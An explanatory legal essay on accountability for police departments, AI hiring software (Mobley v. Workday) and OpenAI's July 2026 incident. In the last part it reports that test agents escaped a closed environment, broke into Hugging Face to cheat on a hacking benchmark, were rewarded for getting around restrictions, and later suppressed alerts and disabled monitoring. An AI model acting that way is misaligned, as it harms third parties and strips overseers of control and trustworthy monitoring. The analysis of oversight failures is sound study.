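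Research on the effects of federal intervention is mixed. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and Civil Rights Litigation*, found modestly fewer civil rights lawsuits against police under consent decrees. Devi and Fryer (2020), in *Policing the Police*, found that homicides fell slightly after most investigations. But in five cities where an investigation followed a widely publicized incident, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years, probably because officers had sharply reduced their contact with the public. The increase is hard to attribute to the investigations alone, since the incidents themselves had damaged relations between police and residents. Neither study measured wrongful arrests.

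Federal intervention was rare even when the Justice Department favoured it. The department opened 69 investigations between 1994 and January 2017, in a country with about 18,000 police agencies. In May 2025 it moved to drop its lawsuits against Minneapolis and Louisville, along with the consent decrees both cities had accepted. It also closed investigations of six other police forces, including Phoenix and Memphis, and withdrew its findings against them. Officials argued that the earlier investigations had relied on flawed methods and incomplete data, and that the decrees would have taken control of policing from local communities.

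State governments can fill part of the gap. Minneapolis, for example, remained bound by a separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights department. Detroit's promises to Williams do not depend on the Justice Department either, because he can ask the court to enforce them until June 28, 2028.

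## Hiring software and the proof of a pattern: Mobley v. Workday

Employers can also face pattern-or-practice suits similar to those the Justice Department brings against police forces. Courts have used statistics in these cases for about fifty years. Hiring software complicates the statistics because one program can screen applicants for thousands of employers. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in federal court in California in February 2023. Workday sells personnel software, including a platform that employers use to collect and screen job applications.

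Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) describes two of these applications. One was to Hewlett Packard, for a job that closely matched the contract work he was already doing there. The other was to Unum, which rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software caused any of the rejections.

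Mobley alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. He claimed both intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, which means using a seemingly neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the case law such knowledge does not establish intent. Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to continue and said Mobley could try to revive the others if he found evidence of intent.

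### When a software vendor counts as an employer

The federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that as a software vendor it was neither. Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because an agency finds candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts elsewhere had held outside companies liable as agents when an employer delegated one of its traditional functions to them. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are such functions. If employers had delegated them to Workday's software, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be liable as their agent.

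Lin relied partly on an older case in which an appeals court held a company liable because the mortality tables it used to run an employer's retirement plan led to higher payments for men. She wrote that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer software that did the same calculation.

Her rule does not cover every vendor. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers the rejections is not an agent either.

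Workday also cited a 1993 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as their employer's agents. Lin replied that supervisors have limited resources and work under their employer's close control, and that neither was true of Workday. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who do not know this. The lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employer knew what the tool did. It seemed that, without liability for agents, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

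Lin's ruling lets an applicant sue the developer of a hiring tool as well as the deployer. It also gives vendors a reason to argue in court that a product plays no active part in hiring, even if they advertise that it does. Workday said on its website that its software could shorten hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In a statement to Fortune (2025), the company said its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control and human oversight".

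### Why one system can count as one policy

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) created a nationwide collective, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It was open to anyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". That phrase covers applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, if the employer received the result or the software rejected them automatically.

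To sue together in this way, people usually have to show that the same decision, policy or plan harmed them all. Large employment cases often fail on a similar requirement. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women because local managers had set pay and promotions largely at their own discretion. The Court distinguished this from a case in which an employer gives every applicant the same biased test. Lin cited that passage and treated Workday's recommendation system as the common policy. The question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for the whole group.

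Suppose the software rates 40 per cent of younger applicants as "strong" but only 30 per cent of older ones with the same qualifications. One employer interviews only applicants with that rating, a second uses it to break ties, and a third ignores it. Older applicants lose many interviews at the first employer, a few at the second and none at the third. But the ratings are equally skewed at all three, and one analysis of the software could show this. Lin made a similar point about a promotions case against Costco, where a nationwide practice justified nationwide statistics even though some regions showed no sign of discrimination.

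Lin held that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants can ask for an order to stop the practice without showing that they would have got the job. She acknowledged that claims for money may depend on each person's qualifications. Her reasoning about the injury is difficult to apply to the third employer, because if an employer never looked at the ratings, it is hard to see how its applicants competed on unequal terms.

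Mobley also faced only a low standard at this stage. He needed plausible allegations of a common policy, supported by statements from four other applicants, and the court would then only notify people who might want to join. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, which could mean hundreds of millions of plaintiffs. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." People had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026), and more than 15,000 did.

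### Workday's case for looking at each employer

In September 2026 the plaintiffs, who had added new members and a claim of sex discrimination, asked Lin to certify classes. Everyone who fits a class's definition is normally included without having to join. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age collective. She has scheduled a hearing on both matters for March 9, 2027.

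Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, and the plaintiffs challenge three of its features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Recruiters at each employer then decide whom to reject. On this view, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

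How much this argument helps Workday depends on what customers can configure. If an employer sets the software to reject anyone without a nursing licence, the employer chose the policy and the software is close to Lin's spreadsheet. If the employer only switches on Candidate Skills Match and receives a rating of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", Workday's design determines how the software compares the CV with the posting. Two companies built the features, which is a better reason to analyse each feature separately than to analyse each of 11,500 customers.

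Workday's objections to the evidence may be harder to answer. It says the plaintiffs have no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Without a comparison between older and younger applicants, a claim of age discrimination is seriously weakened. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, and noted that Workday could see which customers had turned on its AI features. Some of the missing evidence may therefore exist in records that the plaintiffs have not obtained or used.

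The company also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Comparing these two groups is the right approach, but rejection or silence is the wrong measure because most applications fail anyway. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Most applicants would therefore report rejection or silence whether or not the employer used AI. A more useful test would measure how much less often older applicants succeed than younger ones, and whether that gap is wider at employers that switched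 on the features.

A separate legal question could end the age claim. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age discrimination statute allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants. Lin disagreed in a March 2026 ruling, and HR Dive reports that she rejected Workday's argument about Congress's failed attempts to amend the statute to cover applicants. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page reports that in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately. If the Ninth Circuit sides with Workday, the 15,000 people will lose their age claim even if the software was biased. The race, sex and disability claims are brought under other statutes.

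### Discrimination as "standard operating procedure"

The law on pattern-or-practice claims shows how courts distinguish an isolated act of discrimination from an organization's regular conduct, although Mobley is not bringing such a claim. The main precedent is *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), in which the federal government sued a trucking company that had kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. In 1971 the company had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. All eight Black drivers had started after the lawsuit began. The government also presented more than 40 specific incidents of discrimination.

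The Supreme Court held that isolated or accidental acts of discrimination do not prove a pattern or practice. The government had to show that discrimination was the company's regular practice, its "standard operating procedure". A single victim can still sue over one act. A finding of a pattern or practice concerns the organization and requires proof of intent.

The proof has two stages. In the first, the government presents evidence of a discriminatory policy, often a combination of statistics and individuals' accounts. The employer must then show that this evidence is inaccurate or insignificant, for example because the statistics include hiring from before discrimination became illegal. If the employer fails, the court can order it to change its practices without examining any individual's case.

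The second stage concerns compensation for individuals. The government's proof that the organization usually discriminated is a reason to believe that it discriminated in each case, so the court presumes that every member of the group who applied unsuccessfully was a victim of the policy. The employer must then prove that it had a lawful reason for rejecting that person. A rejected driver therefore does not have to show what a particular manager was thinking. Private plaintiffs can use the same method in class actions.

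The numbers in *Teamsters* were so extreme that the Court hardly needed a formula, but it used one later that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The suburban St. Louis district had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. The government said that 15.4 per cent of teachers in the area were Black, so about 62 of the 405 would be expected to be Black. The district wanted to leave out the city of St. Louis, which had been trying to keep its teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7 per cent, and the expected number was about 23.

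The standard deviation measures how far a count normally differs from its expected value by chance. For a series of independent decisions, it is the square root of n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of decisions and p is the probability of the counted result in each one. The Court wrote that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make chance a doubtful explanation.

| Share of Black teachers in the area | Expected | Hired | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
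|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.4% (with the city) | 62.4 | 15 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 5.7% (without the city) | 23.1 | 15 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Depending on the comparison, the same 15 teachers were either strong evidence of discrimination or consistent with chance. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was right. The formula can test whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, but someone has to choose the expected number first. A gap that chance does not explain may still have a lawful cause, such as a difference in qualifications.

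### Proving an effect without proving intent

Disparate impact requires a claimant to prove different things than a pattern or practice does. Lin listed three elements: a significant disparity that harms a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. To defend the practice under Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination by race and sex, the employer must then show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt an equally good alternative with less effect on the group. Under the age statute, the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

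| | One act of intentional discrimination | Pattern or practice | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must prove | The employer rejected this person because of a protected trait | Intentional discrimination was the employer's regular procedure | A specific practice disproportionately harms a protected group |
| Does intent matter? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Role of statistics | Background | Usually central | Nearly always necessary |
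| Employer's usual answer | It had a lawful reason | The evidence is inaccurate or insignificant | The practice has a good business reason |

Disparate impact fits hiring software better than a pattern-or-practice claim does, because a program has no intentions. A developer can train a model on past hiring decisions without wanting to exclude anyone, and the model can still reproduce the preferences of the managers who made those decisions. To prove a pattern or practice, a claimant would need evidence that people at Workday or its customers wanted that result, or knew about the bias and kept it because they wanted its effect.

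On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Opponents of the doctrine argue that it pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. An executive order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute, and Lin created the age collective about three weeks later. The order has made private plaintiffs more important. They have to find their own money and experts, and without a federal agency's investigative powers, they have more trouble filling gaps in an expert's data, like the missing ages in *Mobley*.

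### Forty-one wrong rejections

The *Hazelwood* formula assumes that each decision is independent, so that one applicant's result does not help predict the next applicant's, but this is often false for software.

In a hypothetical example, a vendor says that its screening tool wrongly rejects 1 per cent of qualified applicants. An auditor checks 2,000 qualified applicants and finds that the tool rejected 41. At the vendor's rate, the expected number is 2,000 × 0.01, or 20, and the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 4.45. The excess of 21 is 4.7 standard deviations. If the vendor's figure were right and the errors were independent, a result this high would occur about once in 44,000 audits. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the tool was worse than the vendor claimed.

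Testing for age discrimination also requires the applicants' ages. Suppose half of the 2,000 applicants were over 40. If age made no difference, about 20.5 of the 41 rejected applicants would be over 40, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If 31 were over 40, the excess would be 3.3 standard deviations, which would be evidence of an effect on older applicants.

Now suppose the 2,000 applicants fall into 100 groups of 20 people with similar CVs, such as former soldiers or people whose degrees come from the same foreign university. If the tool misreads one CV in a group, it is likely to misread others. Suppose that the correlation between any two results in the same group is 0.3, where 0 would mean that they were independent and 1 that they were always the same. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, rises by this factor:

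1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The standard deviation rises by a factor of about 2.6 (the square root of 6.7), from 4.45 to 11.5. The excess of 21 errors is now 1.8 standard deviations, below the Court's threshold. For this purpose, the 2,000 applicants provide about as much information as 300 independent ones (2,000 ÷ 6.7).

The reason is clearest in the extreme case, where the tool always treats everyone in a group alike and so accepts or rejects 20 people at a time. With 100 groups and a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each, it would reject two or more groups, and so at least 40 people, in about 26 per cent of audits. An auditor who found 40 wrong rejections would have observed only two events where one was expected, which is not very surprising.

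A larger sample helps only if it includes more kinds of applicant. Suppose the auditor doubles the sample to 4,000 and finds 82 errors, the same rate as before. The excess rises to 2.6 standard deviations if the sample has 200 groups of 20, but stays at about 1.9 if it has 100 groups of 40, because the auditor has mostly collected more copies of the same errors. The auditor can estimate the correlation by checking how the errors are spread across groups. The simple formula is a fair approximation if the original 41 errors are scattered across 41 groups, but badly misleading if they come from three.

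Mobley's own rejections raise the same difficulty. Lin compared them to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants who shared his traits. That was enough to let the case continue, especially alongside the late-night rejections and the alleged bias in the training data. But 100 rejections of one man are weaker statistical evidence than rejections of 100 different people, because anything in his CV that put off one employer may have put off the others.

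Even if each application were independent and had the average one-in-13 chance of success, about one in 3,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. With hundreds of millions of applications a year, many people could have such a run, and they are the most likely to sue. The rejections suggest a common cause, but do not show whether it was race, age, disability or something else.

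### Tracing the errors to a decision

Copied errors are weaker evidence when counted, but they are often easier to trace. Suppose the auditor reads the 41 rejected CVs and finds that 38 show a career break of more than a year. Suppose also that the developer had set the tool to treat any such break as missing experience, and kept that setting after a customer complained six months earlier that it was rejecting good applicants. The developer's choice of setting and its failure to act on the complaint are strong evidence of organizational fault, and would be almost as strong if the audit had found five such rejections instead of 38. If nobody had complained and the developer had tested the tool sensibly before release, the same setting might have been an excusable mistake.

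To prove discrimination, the claimant would still need statistics, but of a different kind, showing that the setting disproportionately harms a protected group, perhaps women who stopped work to raise children. Whether it does depends on how many qualified women and how many qualified men have career breaks. The ordinary formula works better there because thousands of people's careers are much closer to independent of one another than thousands of results from one program.

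If a software setting refers to a protected trait, a claimant may not need statistics. The EEOC accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered the problem by submitting two applications that were identical except for the date of birth and getting an interview only as the younger person. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

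Modern screening models seldom contain readable rules, but the applicant's experiment still works on them. An expert with access to Candidate Skills Match could run thousands of CVs through it twice, changing only the graduation year, and compare the ratings. If CVs regularly scored lower with the earlier graduation year, that would be direct evidence that the software itself responds to a sign of age, and the expert wouldn't need to know any real applicant's age. If the ratings did not change, Workday would have a much better defense than saying that its customers choose their own settings, though the software could still disadvantage older people through other details, such as long work histories or outdated job titles.

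## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

Outsiders can rarely see enough of a company's records to trace a software failure to a decision, as the applicants suing Workday have found. OpenAI, however, published an unusually detailed account of its July 2026 failure. Agents that it was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke in mainly to find ways of cheating on the test. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and no employee committed the break-in, so vicarious liability is a poor fit. The dispute is about how OpenAI's staff handled earlier warnings, and whether the company had told them what to do with such warnings.

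### What staff knew before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses for customers, to find out the most its models could do, and relied on keeping the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, played a smaller part.

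The report makes it possible to reconstruct what different groups of staff knew.

| Date (2026) | Who learned something | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team | Agents were leaving messages for one another through a shared service and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has described no response |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Agents in a hacking test were using the service for messages and as a way towards other systems | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
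| July 5 | Incident responders | The service had an intruder with an administrator's powers | Took it offline, then fixed the known flaws and rebuilt it; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Staff following up a public announcement by Hugging Face | Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | Asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Incident responders | Suspicious activity inside OpenAI came from the same test | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert |
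| July 20 | Incident responders | OpenAI's agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face |

The break-in took place from July 11 to 13, more than six weeks after the internal team's observation and two weeks after the on-call staff gave their advice. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity six days after the break-in ended and told the public on July 21.

### The on-call decision of June 27

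The on-call staff are the easiest people to blame. They had found the agents' message board and misuse of the shared service, and stopping the test then might have prevented the break-in. The substitution test is whether another trained responder, with the same information on the same shift, would have acted differently.

The responders knew that agents in the test had gone beyond their assigned targets. But OpenAI gave no indication that anyone had told them what the internal team saw in May. Agents had also gained administrator-level control of the service the day before the alert, and responders recorded finding this only on July 5. Without those two facts, the alert was easier to dismiss, because responders expect alarms about attacks when a test instructs agents to attack software.

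The responders' authority is less clear. OpenAI wrote that they "advised" that stopping was not required, which suggests that the decision belonged to someone else, but it did not say who that was or whether the responders could have stopped the test themselves. It also cited no written criteria for stopping a test. Responders who receive the most severe alerts can now end an experiment, and OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause or terminate a test. These changes are some evidence that its rules were unclear in June, although companies sometimes rewrite adequate rules after an embarrassing failure.

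The actions of other staff are better evidence. The team that noticed the problem in May apparently did not get it stopped, since the agents kept misusing the service for another month. In July, staff with much more alarming information let testing resume within two days. These groups had different jobs and knew different things, so neither is a perfect comparison for the on-call staff. Still, three groups encountered the problem in six weeks and testing continued each time, so another responder would probably have given the same advice on June 27.

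A cautious colleague might have paused the test anyway, because an escape would do far more harm than a pause. If a pause costs $100,000 in delayed research and an escape would do $10 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1 per cent ($100,000 ÷ $10 million). A responder who was 95 per cent sure that the alert was harmless should therefore still have stopped the test. But few people on call would do that calculation, and someone who halts colleagues' work 20 times for one real emergency may come under pressure to halt it less often.

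A written rule can relieve responders of that pressure. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive. If the June 27 alert had counted as severe, that rule would have required a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. If OpenAI had such a rule in June and the responders ignored it, they would be in much the same position as Matthew Reeves, the Butler Snow partner who used ChatGPT against his firm's instructions. If OpenAI had no such rule, most of the fault lies with whoever left on-call staff to decide without one.

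### Why the leaders did not know

OpenAI says that in early July neither the message board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But the on-call responders had found the board in June, and another team had noticed it in May. OpenAI therefore had notice, because the information had reached people whose job was to deal with it. The leaders' ignorance may excuse them personally, but it is also evidence that the company's reporting lines did not work.

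OpenAI's explanation is that agents can misbehave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognizing the problem takes several kinds of specialist. This is plausible, because a security engineer who finds a compromised service will repair it, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, would also ask why the agents had compromised it and whether they would try again after the repair. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI responded mostly as a security engineer would. Staff revoked the agents' access, closed the known routes and reported the flaw to the software's developer.

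Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8. The decision to resume is stronger evidence of organizational fault than the advice of June 27, because staff had already opened a formal incident, knew how serious the compromise was, and had time to consult colleagues. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or what that person knew about the agents' earlier behaviour.

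In OpenAI's defence, the agents escaped the second time through a different, previously unknown flaw, and a company that fixes every flaw it knows of has taken some care. But agents had been finding ways around the internet restriction since May, so OpenAI could have predicted that they would look for another, even though it could not have predicted the particular flaw. Dennis Thompson would expect only that much foresight from executives.

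Some of the causes go back further, to tasks and rewards that the on-call staff had not chosen. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may be impossible, and in OpenAI's own trials no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for getting around restrictions, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on.

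Before the incident, OpenAI had also chosen to monitor its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour mainly when employees used them for coding, and much less during research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Uber had made a similar choice when it put cameras in its test cars but seldom reviewed the recordings.

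California law generally bars plaintiffs from using later repairs as proof of negligence, so that companies have no reason to delay them. But the state could point out that OpenAI was using this kind of monitoring elsewhere in the company before July, which suggests extending it to hacking tests was feasible.

### What outside investigators could examine

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. Two nonprofits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, independently investigated the agents but not the company. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment. They saw no sign that agents had managed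 to alter the underlying records, which makes the transcripts fairly reliable evidence.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the attack. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. A court would need to examine most of these excluded subjects to decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

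Virtually all the data covered only July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. That period begins on the day testing resumed, so it leaves out the internal team's observation in May, the on-call advice in June and the discovery on July 5. Greenblatt also notes that the investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims.

A narrow investigation has advantages. METR and Redwood Research published their findings by late August, within about five weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to investigate Uber's crash in Tempe. Greenblatt calls OpenAI's release of raw reasoning an excellent precedent, and outsiders could not have studied the agents without it. But no outsider has yet examined how OpenAI ran its tests, as the safety board could at Uber because it had legal powers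 and chose its own questions.

OpenAI also retained experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers, which can let a company keep the experts' work confidential. It is also reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, and it conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals. That review should cover June 27, but OpenAI did not commit in the report to publishing the results.

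### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two organizations as defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It allows for up to 100 more defendants but names no individual.

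Florida took a different approach in June, when its attorney general sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to consumers (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta said of the company's models, "OpenAI failed to keep them contained. OpenAI is responsible" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He also rejected passing the blame to machines, and said that the people who create and operate them must accept responsibility for their actions.

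The case rests on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets officials act against conduct that endangers a community. Both concern what the business did, so the state does not have to identify a careless employee.

California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled customers and the public, because it had promised secure test environments and robust monitoring. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the public should not have to pay to protect itself from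 OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

The state says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack. Missing them may have been careless, but ignoring them would be a more serious fault because OpenAI would have knowingly taken the risk. OpenAI's account supports "missed" for its leaders and something closer to "ignored" for the advice of June 27, though the on-call staff may not have understood what they had found.

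The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI learned of the attack. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face then supplied further evidence linking the agents to the attack. If the technical report is right, OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem, but too late to help Hugging Face.

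### The alleged obstruction and the remedies

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state says the company answered subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) gives this accusation as much prominence as the hacking. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

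Companies often object that a subpoena asks for too much, so an incomplete answer is not always obstruction. A judge would have to compare what the state requested with what OpenAI handed over. The internal messages from June 27 and July 5 to 7 would be especially important because they would show what staff told their managers, which a few dozen messages to outsiders are unlikely to show.

According to Smalley, the state wants a court order against unfair practices, the return of money that people and organizations lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant it proves responsible. Boone (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

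The size of the penalties depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, the total would be 80 × $2,500, or $200,000 per defendant and $400,000 for the two named organizations. If the judge instead counted each customer whom OpenAI had misled about safety, one million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the claim that it let its agents escape, even though the escapes did the direct damage. The court order matters more than either sum for changing how OpenAI tests its models.

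The Unfair Competition Law may not fit the case well. The legal news service MLex (2026) reported in August that some observers thought consumer protection statutes were poorly suited to internal tests of products that nobody can buy. The prototype behind most of the attack was such a product. The deception claim partly avoids this problem because it concerns OpenAI's statements to users of its commercial products. The nuisance claim avoids it entirely because a business can endanger the public without selling anything.

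### Whether every laboratory has the same problem

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone reports that Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions.

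Other companies have also had incidents. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites attempted or successful intrusions by OpenAI's agents at a university library and an Australian government health database. It also cites a false tip to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote-count data, both of which news reports attributed to Anthropic's models.

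If every laboratory has the same problem, one careless employee or bad manager is less likely to be the cause, but the laboratories could all be careless in the same way. According to CyberScoop, METR has told Congress that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or restrain those models with written instructions. If that is common practice, OpenAI can argue that it did what its competitors did, but a court could still find the practice unreasonable.

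OpenAI's reply would be stronger if its competitors had received similar warnings and also kept testing. The general difficulty of controlling agents does not explain why information about a particular shared service did not reach the people in charge of responding to incidents.

### Would 80 incidents show a pattern?

The California Attorney General says OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state does not need to prove a pattern or practice under either law, but a judge has more reason to supervise a company that is likely to repeat its conduct. Judges also consider how many violations there were and how long they lasted when setting penalties.

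A total of 80 is hard to interpret without the number of tests. OpenAI says it has reviewed millions of model runs since the incident. If, hypothetically, it had carried out 8 million runs and lost control in one of every 100,000, there would have been 80 incidents. OpenAI could fairly call such failures rare, but a company that knows its failure rate and plans 8 million runs should expect about 80 of them and can't call each one a surprise. It needs a way to notice them quickly and limit the damage, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had got out.

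The incidents may not be independent either. If 60 of the 80 happened through one shared service in the same few weeks, then, like a hiring tool's copied errors, they are closer to one fault than to 60 separate lapses. But OpenAI could have prevented most of them by acting on the first few.

The dates are therefore more informative than the total.

| When most of the 80 incidents happened | What a court could infer |
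|---|---|
| Before May 26 | OpenAI had little warning, unless similar incidents had occurred earlier |
| May 26 to July 5 | Some staff knew, but the company had no effective way to pass on what they knew |
| July 5 to July 21 | OpenAI resumed testing after a serious compromise without dealing with its cause |
| After July 21 | The problem continued after the leaders knew and had promised changes |

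Incidents in the last period would be the best evidence of a pattern, just as recurrence counts against a compliance program under the US sentencing guidelines. The evidence on dates is mixed. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that most of the cases OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June. But Boone reports that OpenAI also disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This failure differs from an escape, but it also concerns OpenAI's ability to control its agents, and OpenAI had promised in August to improve its monitoring.

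Comparing OpenAI's incident count with other companies' could be unfair, because OpenAI found many of its incidents by searching old records. How it responded to each discovery is better evidence, if outsiders can see the response.

### Who decides what counts as an incident

OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Smalley that it had created a framework for "additional identification and disclosure of misalignment". Misalignment here means model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. OpenAI's staff have the logs, and the company decides which events qualify unless a reporting law supplies its own definition.

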